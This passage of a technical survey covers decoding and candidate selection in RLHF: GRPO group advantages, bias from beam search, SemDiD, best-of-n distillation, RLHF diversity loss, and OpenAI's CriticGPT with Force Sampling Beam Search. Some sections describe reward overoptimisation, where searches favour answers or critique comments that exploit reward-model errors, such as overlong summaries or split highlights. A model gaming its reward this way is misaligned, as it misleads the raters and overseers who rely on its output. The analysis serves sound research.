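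The reward model adds an error that more search doesn't reduce. This part of the bound is 2√(C̄ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the policy's ordinary answers and C̄ is 1 divided by the probability of the whole right answer. With ε² = 0.0001 and a probability of 0.8 per token, this term is 0.19 for a 20-token answer. For 100 tokens, it is far above 1, the largest possible reward, so the bound is uninformative. He et al. also prove that this dependence is unavoidable for their search in the worst case.

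The threshold in the proof depends on the right token's probability, which is unknown in advance. The practical version instead sets the threshold at 0.3 times the highest estimated probability, which is the min-p rule with a base value of 0.3. In the main tests, which used a simulated language model and a noisy reward model, the filtered search had its largest lead on the hardest problems, and its performance declined less than best-of-n's as answers got longer. The paper leaves the use of a process reward model during the search to future work.

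## Candidate generation inside reinforcement learning from human feedback

In RLHF, candidates serve as training data, first for the reward model and then for the policy, so the decoding method affects both models. Best-of-n and step-by-step search instead use candidates to improve a single answer and leave the models unchanged.

### Comparisons between similar answers

A reward model learns nothing from comparing two identical answers, because they get the same score whatever the model's weights are and the loss stays at 0.69. If two of four candidates are identical, the six possible pairs give only three distinct comparisons between different answers.

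Nearly identical answers can be worse for training a reward model than exact duplicates. When two answers differ only by a comma, the rater's choice is close to random, and the reward model may learn to score answers by their commas.

Comparisons can't teach a reward model to penalize an error that all the candidates share. Suppose every answer to a medical question gives the same wrong dose. A rater who notices the error can still only say which answer is better in other respects, and any penalty the reward model applies for the dose cancels out of the difference in scores. At least one candidate has to give a different dose before these comparisons can teach the model that the dose is wrong.

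### Group advantages

Many developers now update the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO. PPO usually needs a second model to estimate how well the policy should do on a prompt. As *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward. Each answer gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

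Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Here are some groups of four:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 2.01, 1.99, 1.99, 2.01 | 2 | 0.01 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |

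A group whose answers all get the same reward, such as the first group or one with four zeros, provides no training signal. A small constant added to the standard deviation avoids dividing by zero. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, all G independent answers in a group get the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For p = 0.9 and G = 8, that is 43%. If the eight answers consist of four copies each of two independent answers, the probability rises to 82%.

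The last row shows a different problem with near-copies, whose scores may differ only because of their wording. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a difference of 0.02 count as much as a difference of 2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a later report from the same company, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This makes the advantages ±0.5 in the second row and only ±0.01 in the last.

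Developers can also discard uninformative groups. *TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) ranks groups by the standard deviation of their rewards and trains on the top quarter. This avoids useless updates, but the policy has already generated the other three quarters. A decoding method that produces more varied groups could avoid some of this wasted computation.

### Why search results bias the update

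The usual policy gradient is an average over the policy's own samples:

∇J = average of A(y) ∇log π(y), with y sampled from π

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, and J is the policy's average reward. The formula requires each answer to appear as often as the policy would produce it. Beam search doesn't meet this requirement because it returns the same high-scoring answers every time.

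Suppose a policy has three possible answers, and a beam of width 2 always returns the two most probable. The last two columns show how strongly an update would push each answer's logit up or down. Both columns use advantages without the division.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Average push from samples | Push from the beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
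| C | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.09 | 0 |

Training on ordinary samples would mostly move probability from B to C, the best answer. Beam search returns only A and B on every run, so training on its candidates moves probability from B to A.

The standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each answer's contribution by π(y)/μ(y), where μ(y) is the probability that the decoding method returns y. Its more common use, described in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, is to let developers reuse answers from an earlier version of the policy if they stored the answers' probabilities. Without these weights, the basic policy gradient needs fresh samples from the latest version.

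Importance weights can't correct for the beam search in the example, because μ(C) is zero and weighting has no effect on an answer that never appears. Even when a search has some randomness, μ(y) may be very hard to calculate. Stochastic beam search is an exception, since its noise gives every answer a chance of appearing and allows researchers to compute suitable weights.

PPO and GRPO use a probability ratio between the policy being updated and the version that generated the answers. It doesn't solve this problem, because both methods assume that the answers are ordinary samples from that version.

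Even top-p sampling breaks this assumption slightly. In the soup example, p = 0.9 removes "salty" and raises "hot" from 0.67 to 0.73. If training then computes the probability over the full vocabulary, the ratio for "hot" is 0.91 before the policy has changed. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that this mismatch destabilises training. The fix is to record which tokens the truncation removed at each position and remove the same ones when computing the new probabilities, so that the ratio starts at 1. This works because truncation is a simple rule that training can repeat, which is much harder to do with a whole search.

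### Searching without moving too far from the policy

Tree search can partly avoid the problem by sampling every new piece of text from the current policy and choosing only where to branch. *OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studies the bias that remains.

If a solution has one first half and three different second halves, training that adds up all the text counts the second halves three times as much as it should relative to the first. Giving each second half a weight of 1/3 corrects this. If one of them splits again into two, each new branch gets 1/6. Lu and colleagues prove that these weights give the same average update as ordinary samples, as long as the branching points don't depend on what comes after them.

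The experiment used a 1.7-billion-parameter model with rewards for correct answers, and measured how far each average update was from a reference based on independent samples. Without extra branches, the relative error was 0.125. Even an unbiased method would show some error, because the reference itself came from a limited number of samples. With 15 extra continuations per branching point, the error rose to 0.488 without weights but stayed between 0.122 and 0.126 with them.

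A useful search uses the results to decide where to branch, but this violates the condition in the proof. Lu and colleagues' method returns to points where the policy would be expected to do better than the recorded attempt did, so they can only bound the bias. In training, the method still beat PPO on all four language models tested, by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points in average accuracy and 0.4 to 2.3 points in pass@32.

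Djuhera and colleagues accept the bias more openly, and don't claim that their update is an unbiased estimate of the usual gradient. They train agents that act over several turns, such as a player crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, and use beam search at each turn to choose among actions sampled from the policy. They treat the search as a way to find better behaviour for the policy to learn, and rely on the limits in PPO and GRPO to keep each update small.

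A 3-billion-parameter model's results on the lake task show how much this can achieve. The policy doesn't use search during testing.

| Beam width in training | KL divergence from the policy, per step | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 48.7% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 60.7% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 61.3% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 60.9% |
| 20 | 0.31 | 53.8% |
| 30 | 0.48 | 45.1% |

A narrow beam helped a lot, but a beam 30 wide did worse than no search. Generating four times as many ordinary attempts raised the success rate only to 49.8%, so extra computation doesn't explain the narrow beam's gain. However, the search used hints about the player's progress that the ordinary attempts didn't have. A game with a known goal is also an easier setting than human preferences. The table is stronger evidence that too much search can hurt than that any particular width is safe.

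### Semantic-guided diverse decoding

*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces SemDiD, a search designed to make candidates differ in meaning rather than wording. Like diverse beam search, it divides the beam into groups, and it normally returns one answer from each. The first group uses greedy decoding. Each of the others samples several continuations, usually up to ten tokens or the next punctuation mark, and a small embedding model turns each partial answer into a vector.

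Two scores measure diversity:

- **Directional guidance.** Subtracting the question's vector from a partial answer's vector gives the direction in which the answer has moved. Each group has its own target direction, at right angles to those of the other groups, and a continuation scores higher if it moves that way. The first group's target is its own direction, and the others start from random ones.
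- **Repulsion between groups.** A continuation scores lower if its vector is close to the best partial answer in any other group.

Directional guidance matters most at the start, when the partial answers are short and their vectors are similar. Its weight falls steadily over the first ten steps, and after that only repulsion remains. A random direction may be a poor guide to a particular problem, so the search doesn't follow it to the end.

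A third score is meant to keep quality up. It uses the policy's token probabilities, with two adjustments. Tokens late in an answer or late in a sentence tend to be more probable whatever their quality, so they count for less, and a cap stops very confident tokens from dominating. The search rejects any continuation whose quality falls below a limit based on the greedy group's lowest score. For the rest, it combines the surplus quality Q and the diversity D as

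2QD / (Q + D)

A continuation with Q = 0.9 and D = 0.1 scores 0.18, while one with Q = 0.5 and D = 0.5 scores 0.5. The score therefore favours candidates that are reasonably good on both measures.

Using probability as a lower limit makes sense because, in Shi and colleagues' tests, very improbable answers were usually wrong, while requiring a high probability excluded many correct ones. The paper's formulas leave the exact limit unclear, though. They define quality as a probability but cap it at −0.8, which is possible only for a log probability. The limit is a quarter of the greedy group's score, and if that score is negative, a quarter of it is a higher and therefore stricter limit than the full score.

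#### The best-of-n tests

With 25 candidates per question from a 3-billion-parameter model, SemDiD improved coverage (pass@k) by 1.4% to 5.2% across the benchmarks. Its candidates were also further apart in embedding distance (0.371) than those from determinantal beam search (0.336) or sampling at temperature 1 (0.241), but this is to be expected because the method directly optimises a similar distance.

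Coverage is a weak measure on some of these tests. ARC-Challenge consists mostly of science questions with four options, so 25 random guesses would include the right option 99.9% of the time. SemDiD reached 82.4%, and a higher score could mean only that the model tried more of the options. Coverage is more informative on maths problems with open answers, such as GSM8K, where SemDiD reached 98.1%. When a separate model chose the best candidate, SemDiD was still ahead on every test, but by modest margins.

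The methods in this comparison also produce the same number of candidates but use different amounts of computation. With typical settings of three partial answers per group and three continuations of each, SemDiD generates about nine times as much text per answer as plain sampling. Much of this runs in parallel, and Shi and colleagues report that the search takes only 25% to 35% longer than ordinary group beam search. Still, plain sampling could produce many more than 25 candidates with the same amount of computation.

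#### The training results

Shi and colleagues used SemDiD to generate the candidates for three training algorithms. A program checked the final answers on GSM8K, and a reward model scored summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy was 1.8% to 2.1% higher than with the best other decoding method. The best result on GSM8K, 88.2%, came from GRPO with 60 candidates per question. With 5 candidates, the decoding methods gave nearly the same results.

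The proposed explanation is that more varied answers are less likely to be all correct or all incorrect, so more groups have nonzero advantages to train on. Removing any one part of the method lowered GRPO's accuracy by 1.1 to 2.3 points, with the largest drop from removing the formula that balances quality and diversity.

SemDiD doesn't solve the problem of biased updates, because it finds its outputs by search and its first answer is always the greedy one. Shi and colleagues describe no importance weights or other correction. The bias matters for GRPO and RLOO, which both compare each answer with the rest of its group. It matters less for the third algorithm, which trains on preference pairs that needn't be the policy's own samples.

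With SemDiD, the group mean no longer estimates the policy's average reward. If the policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time, a correct answer in a typical group gets an advantage of about +0.33. If SemDiD returns a group in which only half the answers are correct, each correct one gets +1. The update then reinforces each correct answer about three times as strongly, even though the policy can nearly always answer the question.

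The bias evidently didn't cancel the benefit in these experiments, since diverse and determinantal beam search also trained better policies than independent sampling. But the models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the search generated much more text per candidate for a gain of about two points. Comparing SemDiD with ordinary sampling in groups nine times as large would show whether the search is worth the extra computation.

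### Training on selected candidates

Another way to avoid the problem is to imitate good candidates instead of estimating the policy gradient. Rejection sampling here means sampling n answers to each prompt, keeping those with the highest rewards, and training the policy to reproduce them. Djuhera and colleagues mention one well-known version, RAFT, which Dong, Xiong and colleagues introduced in 2023. The candidates can come from any decoding method, because the loss is the same one developers use for human-written answers.

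Rejection sampling is simple, but the model learns nothing from the discarded answers, whereas GRPO also lowers the probability of bad ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* argues that a model gains most from its own mistakes. However, it leaves out of the update any bad answers that the policy has since become much less likely to give, because they can destabilise training.

Best-of-n distillation has a more exact aim, which is to train a policy whose single answers have the same distribution as the output of best-of-n. Best-of-n makes an answer with rank u(y) among the starting policy's answers more likely by a factor of n·u(y)ⁿ⁻¹. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, train the policy to minimise its KL divergence from this target. Leaving out a constant, that means maximising

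average of (n − 1) log u(y) − KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

with y sampled from the new policy. For n = 16, an answer better than half of the starting policy's answers gets −10.4 from the first term. One better than 90% gets −1.6, and one better than 99% gets −0.15. Most of the pressure is therefore against mediocre answers, with little extra reward for being exceptional. Only the order of the scores matters, as in best-of-n itself.

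The user then gets something close to the best of 16 answers, although the policy generates only one. But the policy also learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates, and its answers become less varied. An answer of median quality is about 2,000 times less likely under the target distribution for n = 16 than before.

### How RLHF narrows the candidates

Standard RLHF has a similar effect. For a reward r and a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy is

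π*(y) ∝ π_start(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

A small error in the reward model can make a good answer rare. Suppose two answers are equally good and the starting policy chooses between them 60:40. If the reward model scores the first one 0.1 higher and β is 0.05, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of e², and the split becomes 92:8.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, on summarisation and instruction-following. The models trained with RLHF generalised better to new kinds of input, but their answers to the same prompt were much less varied.

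Their models are old, but later work has found related effects in reasoning models. Pan and colleagues list diversity collapse among the main problems of training these models with reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more when both had many attempts. The rewards came from automatic checks rather than human judgements, so noisy raters can't fully explain the effect.

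An invented example with two questions shows how this can happen:

| Model | Question 1, one attempt | Question 2, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 5% | 33% | 98% |
| After training | 95% | 0.1% | 48% | 53% |

Training made the model better at giving a single answer but much worse as a source of candidates. Developers who plan to use best-of-n with a large n should therefore measure pass@k after training, because the loss may not show up in average accuracy.

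### Getting the variety back

Raising the temperature is the obvious remedy, but it also causes more errors. Other methods change the training or the prompt.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes how developers choose preference pairs. Developers usually pair the highest-reward answer, as the preferred one, with the lowest-reward answer, as the rejected one. This method instead collects a set of high-reward answers and a set of low-reward ones, then prefers the most unusual answer in the first set and rejects the most common answer in the second. This trains the policy to give good answers that are less typical. The method relies on a measure of how unusual an answer is, and a poor measure can lead it to reward odd wording.

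Verbalized sampling needs no training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), who proposed it in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the loss of diversity to raters' liking for familiar text. If the reward includes a bonus of α log π_start(y) for typical answers, the best policy for equally good answers becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_start(y)^(1 + α/β)

Suppose four equally funny jokes have starting probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If α is four times β, the exponent is 5 and the probabilities become 0.79, 0.19, 0.02 and 0.0008. The chance that 16 samples include the least likely joke falls from 81% to about 1%.

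Verbalized sampling means prompting the model for several answers in one response, each with a probability, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. The idea is that a model tends to give the most typical reply, which is one particular joke when the prompt requests a joke, but a varied list when it requests a list with probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report that creative writing produced this way was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as writing produced by asking directly.

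The method works with any model that follows instructions, even if its token probabilities are hidden. But the answers aren't independent, because the model writes each one after seeing those before it, and the probabilities it states are generated text, not measurements of its actual probabilities. Because the candidates also come from a different prompt, using them to update the policy on the original prompt would cause the same kind of bias as using the results of a search.

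### Beam search after preference training

Training also changes what a search for probable text will find. In an ordinary language model, the most probable text is often bad, but after preference training, probability partly reflects the reward. Taking logarithms in the formula for the best policy gives

β log π*(y) = r(y) + β log π_start(y) − constant

Searching for the most probable answer then means looking for one with both a high reward and a reasonable probability under the starting policy.

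*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) extends this to partial answers. It studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In theory, the log probability that an ideal DPO policy assigns to a partial answer already includes the value of continuing from that point, so plain beam search can replace a search guided by a value model.

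Rafailov and colleagues tested the idea with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries of 256 posts with the summaries people had preferred in the original data. Using 5 beams instead of one improved the win rate by 10% to 15%, which they consider similar to published gains from searches with a separate value model. With more than 5 beams, the summaries became far longer and won less often, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers.

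Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as overoptimisation, with the wider search exploiting errors in the reward that the policy has learned. The increase in length gives some support to this view, because a raw sum of log probabilities favours short answers. Something else must have made the summaries longer, plausibly a learned preference for length, though a length correction in the beam search could also have contributed.

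The result comes from one small model, one task and one judge, so a beam width of 5 isn't a general recommendation. Rafailov and colleagues suggest a safer arrangement, based on earlier work with reasoning models, in which a separate model samples complete candidates and the DPO policy's probabilities only rank them. The ranking can still favour a bad answer, but only if the separate model produces one.

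## Force Sampling Beam Search: searching for a fuller critique

A critic can review the same program many times and report different errors each time, so critiques can be candidates too. Force Sampling Beam Search, OpenAI's method for CriticGPT, uses a reward model to choose among critiques. It also makes the critic keep writing after it would normally stop.

### Training on inserted bugs

CriticGPT puts a marker before each passage it quotes, and McAleese and colleagues call the quoted passage a highlight. In the "/safedir" example, CriticGPT also highlights the line that opens the file, with the comment that read-only access doesn't accommodate people who might want to write. This comment is closer to a nitpick than the one on the path check.

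Most of the training data came from a procedure the researchers call tampering. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written, added a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. Contractors could also test their bugs on a critic, and OpenAI asked them to check that it missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The team didn't enforce this requirement strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

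The same contractor then compared four critiques of the tampered code, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own bug descriptions. Since contractors knew what was wrong with the code, they could easily tell whether a critique had caught it. With ordinary code, they would have had to check obscure claims, and they might have overlooked a serious problem that every critique missed. Critics trained without tampered code did much worse in automated tests when GPT-4 rated them.

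The rest of the training followed the usual RLHF loop with PPO. OpenAI instructed contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks.

### A precise critic that stops early

McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on two sets of code with known bugs. One contained inserted bugs that they had kept out of training. The other contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and an earlier rater had pointed out. The inserted bugs were harder to find and more severe on average, but also more like the training data.

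Without search, the trained critic caught far more inserted bugs than ChatGPT did when prompted to write critiques. By a rough extrapolation, a model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many.

On natural bugs, the critic made fewer false claims than ChatGPT, but its critiques could be less comprehensive. McAleese and colleagues think this was partly because training had made the critic more cautious, and partly because it was trained less than the production version of ChatGPT. The critic had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. It had also learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

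Sampling more critiques is a poor way to get a fuller one if the critic almost always stops early. Suppose it stops with probability 0.8 after each comment. Then only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of its critiques have four or more comments, and a set of 28 samples has about a 20% chance of including even one. The critic may therefore be able to identify a fourth problem but almost never include it in a critique.

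### The search, round by round

Force Sampling Beam Search gets around this by writing the start of the next comment for the critic. It works as follows:

1. Add the marker that opens a highlight, so that the critic has to quote a passage and comment on it. Sample four continuations.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the end-of-text token from both, along with the last paragraph if it contains no highlight. Add the marker again and sample four continuations of each, which makes eight longer critiques.
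4. Score these, keep the best two, and continue in the same way until there have been four rounds.
5. Rank the critiques from all four rounds and return the best.

The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 8, for a total of 28. In general, with n continuations, k survivors and d rounds, the total is n × (k × (d − 1) + 1).

CriticGPT often ends with a remark such as "These issues must be addressed", so the third step removes the last paragraph if it contains no highlight. Otherwise, the next comment would come after the conclusion.

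Every continuation in Force Sampling Beam Search runs to the end of a critique, so an ordinary reward model for whole critiques can score it. The step-by-step search described earlier needs a process reward model because it has to score unfinished solutions. The final ranking also includes the short critiques from the early rounds, so the search can still return a critique with a single good comment if all the later comments are bad.

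A round can add more than one comment, because the critic may go on to other problems after the forced one. When the researchers ran the search with ChatGPT as the critic, some settings selected critiques with an average of seven highlights after only four rounds.

### The price of another comment

The last step picks the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights

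Take three critiques with invented scores:

| Critique | Highlights | Reward-model score | Total, modifier 0.1 | Total, modifier 0.2 | Total, modifier 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 1.2 | **1.4** | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Medium | 4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | **1.7** | 2.5 |
| Long | 6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | **2.7** |

The search selects the short critique when the modifier is below 0.15, the medium one when it is between 0.15 and 0.3, and the long one when it is above 0.3. The modifier sets how large a drop in reward-model score the search accepts for each additional highlight, so at 0.2 it accepts another highlight if the score falls by less than 0.2.

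With a modifier of 0.4, the search therefore returns the long critique, even though the reward model scores it 0.9 lower than the short one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means a rater would prefer the short critique about 71% of the time. Returning the long critique can still make sense if missing a bug does more harm than annoying the rater with a few weak comments.

A reasonable critique can lose at every value of the modifier. For example, if the medium critique had a score of 0.7, the modifier would have to be above 0.25 for it to beat the short one and below 0.2 for it to beat the long one.

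The modifier applies only to the final choice. During the search, the reward-model score alone determines which two critiques are kept. Someone who wants a longer or shorter critique can therefore change the modifier and choose again from the same 28 critiques.

McAleese and colleagues chose four modifiers to match the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of critique length in the search. For the trained critic, these gave averages of 2, 3, 4 and 5 highlights. The paper's standard version of CriticGPT uses the third setting.

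### Results with the search

Contractors rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. On natural bugs, higher modifiers produced more comprehensive critiques but also more hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. So the search let the researchers choose a balance between comprehensiveness and these problems, but it didn't remove the trade-off.

The same search with ChatGPT as the critic also made critiques more comprehensive, but did not reach high precision at any setting. Both searches used the same reward model, so the difference came from the model writing the critiques.

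The table gives the preference rates on natural bugs, with a tie counting as half a win. All three comparisons used CriticGPT with the search.

| Comparison | First option preferred | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Person with CriticGPT over a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

Two of these round to 63% and are easy to confuse. The 63% in the paper's abstract is for CriticGPT against people, while the 63% in OpenAI's announcement is for CriticGPT against ChatGPT. The intervals are also narrower than the usual 95% intervals. A 95% interval for CriticGPT against people would run from roughly 58% to 67%, so the preference is clear but its size is less certain.

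On inserted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The natural bugs probably reflect ordinary use better, because the critic hadn't trained mainly on bugs of that kind. However, they include only bugs a person had already found.

The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code and look things up. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They add that some people could surely outperform the models, so these results compare CriticGPT with OpenAI's usual contractors, not with the best available reviewers.

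### People editing the critic's comments

The researchers also gave some contractors a critique written by CriticGPT to start from. The contractors often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often added new ones or edited the wording.

These teams wrote much more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, though no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They also included fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT did alone. For a given level of comprehensiveness, the teams made fewer false claims than the search did with any modifier.

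This makes sense because the modifier treats all highlights alike. Lowering it favours a shorter critique, which may lose good comments along with bad ones, whereas a person can delete a false comment and keep the others. But people could accept a convincing false comment, and OpenAI reported that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems.

### Finding problems in "flawless" answers

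McAleese and colleagues also ran the trained critic, without the search, on a large number of ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater scored "flawless" answers similarly low only 6% of the time.

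The comparison suggests that the critic can find errors people miss, even outside the subject it was trained on. But it doesn't measure how much a critique helps with a given answer. The 24% is a share of only the answers in which the critic reported a problem, and these may have been worse to begin with. The reviewer didn't confirm a serious problem in the other 76%.

The reward model also helped the researchers choose which answers to check. When they started with the answers whose critiques scored highest, they found more real problems and fewer hallucinated ones. The reward model was trained only on comparisons within a task, but its scores were evidently comparable enough between tasks to help with this choice.

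Force Sampling Beam Search begins by forcing a comment on every answer, so it can't report that an answer has no errors. Both main test sets contained only code with known bugs, so they don't measure how many false alarms the search raises on correct code. A practical system would need a separate way to decide when to ask for a critique.

### Near-copies in the beam

Nothing in the search makes the two surviving critiques differ. Suppose a program has an insecure path check and also rounds a total too early, and the first round produces these critiques with invented scores:

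| First comment | Reward-model score |
|---|---|
| The path check is insecure | 1.1 |
| An attacker could bypass the path check | 1.0 |
| The code rounds the total too early | 0.8 |
| A variable has an unclear name | 0.1 |

The search keeps the first two, which report the same bug. Rohatgi and colleagues note that reward-guided beam search does nothing to maintain diversity, because it is designed only to maximise the reward.

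This is less harmful here than in a maths solution, where two copies of a wrong first step can make every answer wrong. Both surviving critiques are correct, and the critic can still mention the rounding error in a later round. Its input also includes the comments it has already written, which may help it produce a new one. But the second critique in the beam adds little, and the critic may not return to a bug that it rarely detects.

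*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a search over answers in which a judge scores each distinct partial answer after every line, and the search extends the best ones. Scoring only distinct answers prevents exact duplicates from taking up several places, but the search would still keep both comments about the path check. It also lets an answer end whenever the policy produces its end-of-text token, whereas Force Sampling Beam Search removes the token and continues.

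CriticGPT's format would allow a stronger rule, in which the search could compare the highlighted passages and keep only the best critique for each one. This would preserve the rounding comment in the example. McAleese and colleagues don't report trying this. They also don't compare their search with ranking 28 ordinary critiques by the same formula, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from forcing extra comments rather than from having more candidates.

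### Comments that please the reward model

The search uses the same reward model that PPO used to train the critic. False comments that the reward model tends to overrate may therefore already be common among the candidates, and the search selects for them again. Another weakness is that the length modifier counts highlights rather than separate errors, so a critique that splits one complaint into two highlights gets the bonus twice.

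Forced comments may also be harder to score. The critic would often have stopped before writing them, so the reward model's training data may include few like them.

Some evidence suggests that these problems weren't severe. The search compares only 28 critiques, and the reported gains are in human ratings, not the reward model's scores. But contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for natural errors with no reference description. A plausible claim about a bug that doesn't exist could mislead them and the reward model in the same way.

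### What the experiments left untested

OpenAI wanted to improve the models that learn from human ratings. An ideal test would be to train one model on ratings from people who used the critic and another on ratings from people who didn't, then compare the models. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data, but acknowledged that a critic could also introduce consistent biases.

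One experiment came closer to testing whether critiques improve judgements. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, and they couldn't run the code. Critiques of both solutions gave them no significant help. The researchers suspect the cause was a mismatch in computation, because they had sampled many solutions to find a correct one but only one critique of each solution. The test used an early critic without the search, and they didn't study whether giving the critic more computation would have helped.

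The code in the main experiments was short, usually a single block from a chat answer. The critic couldn't look through other files, and its format would make it harder to highlight an error that depends on several distant parts of a program. OpenAI later built a separate code reviewer, which faces the same trade-off between missed bugs and false alarms.

### Sampling separate critiques and ranking them

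CriticGPT builds one critique with several comments, whereas an earlier OpenAI project sampled several short critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries by imitating human-written critiques, without reinforcement learning. For each summary, the model wrote eight critiques at temperatures from 0 to 1. The researchers removed duplicates, ranked the rest by a helpfulness score and showed them all to a labeller.

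The model produced this score itself. When asked whether a critique was valid and helpful, it gave probabilities to "Yes" and "No", and the score was

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" had a probability of 0.6 and "No" had 0.2, the score would be 0.75.

Removing exact duplicates still left many critiques that said the same thing. In one sample, the model generated eight critiques at a single temperature, and the five that remained after this step were all about the word "principals", which should have been "principles". Three suggested the right correction in almost the same words and scored between 0.58 and 0.73. The other two suggested adding an "l" or an "a", and scored 0.13 and 0.15. Ranking the critiques by score separated the good corrections from the bad ones, but it couldn't add critiques of other problems.

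Saunders and colleagues had also tried training the model to write a list of critiques at once, which they thought might reduce duplicates. They dropped this to keep the experiment simple. CriticGPT's longer format might also reduce duplicates, because each comment follows the earlier ones.

Even with duplicates, seeing more critiques helped people find more problems. An early experiment gave these averages per summary:

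| Critiques generated | Problems the labeller reported | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 6.3 |

Labellers could have reported more problems because they accepted bad suggestions. To check this, the researchers asked people to write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers found the flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The summary writers considered 71% of the labellers' critiques valid with the model's help and 73% without it, so labellers found more flaws with little or no loss of precision.

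#### Keeping only the best critique

Saunders and colleagues also applied best-of-N selection to critiques to help the model revise its own summaries. Revisions based on the best-scoring critique seemed better than revisions without a critique, but those based on a single unselected critique did not. However, when the model wrote several revisions without a critique and kept the best, they seemed at least as good, so critiques may not have been the best use of the extra computation.

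A single critique also leaves out useful information. In another test, people chose the better summary more reliably when they judged eight critiques of each summary than when they saw only the highest-scoring critique. A critique may score highly for helpfulness because it identifies a small mistake that is easy to confirm, such as a misspelt word, rather than the most serious error.

Saunders and colleagues also used human ratings of the critiques to choose among several summaries. Choosing from four worked better than choosing from two, but choosing from eight may have been worse than from four. The results were noisy, though the pattern resembles overoptimisation.

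They found that their models could often tell that a summary was flawed without being able to explain the flaw. For code, McAleese and colleagues found many cases of the reverse. They trained classifiers to detect whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A model that gives a program a good score may therefore find the bug when it writes a critique.

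### Later work on selecting critiques

No independent replication of Force Sampling Beam Search seems to have appeared by October 2026. A close replication would be difficult because the researchers used data from ChatGPT's production training and didn't release it. Some later studies test related methods.

*Critique-Coder* (2025) used critiques to choose among programs. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 10 solutions to each problem in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and then wrote 64 critiques of each solution. The researchers chose the solution that the most critiques had judged correct, but this didn't improve the results. The paper's explanation is that the model can't reliably criticise its own work when it sees only the final program, without the reasoning that produced it. The experiment had no reward model to rank the critiques, so it isn't a direct test of OpenAI's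 method, but it suggests that sampling more critiques is little use when the critic can't recognise the errors.

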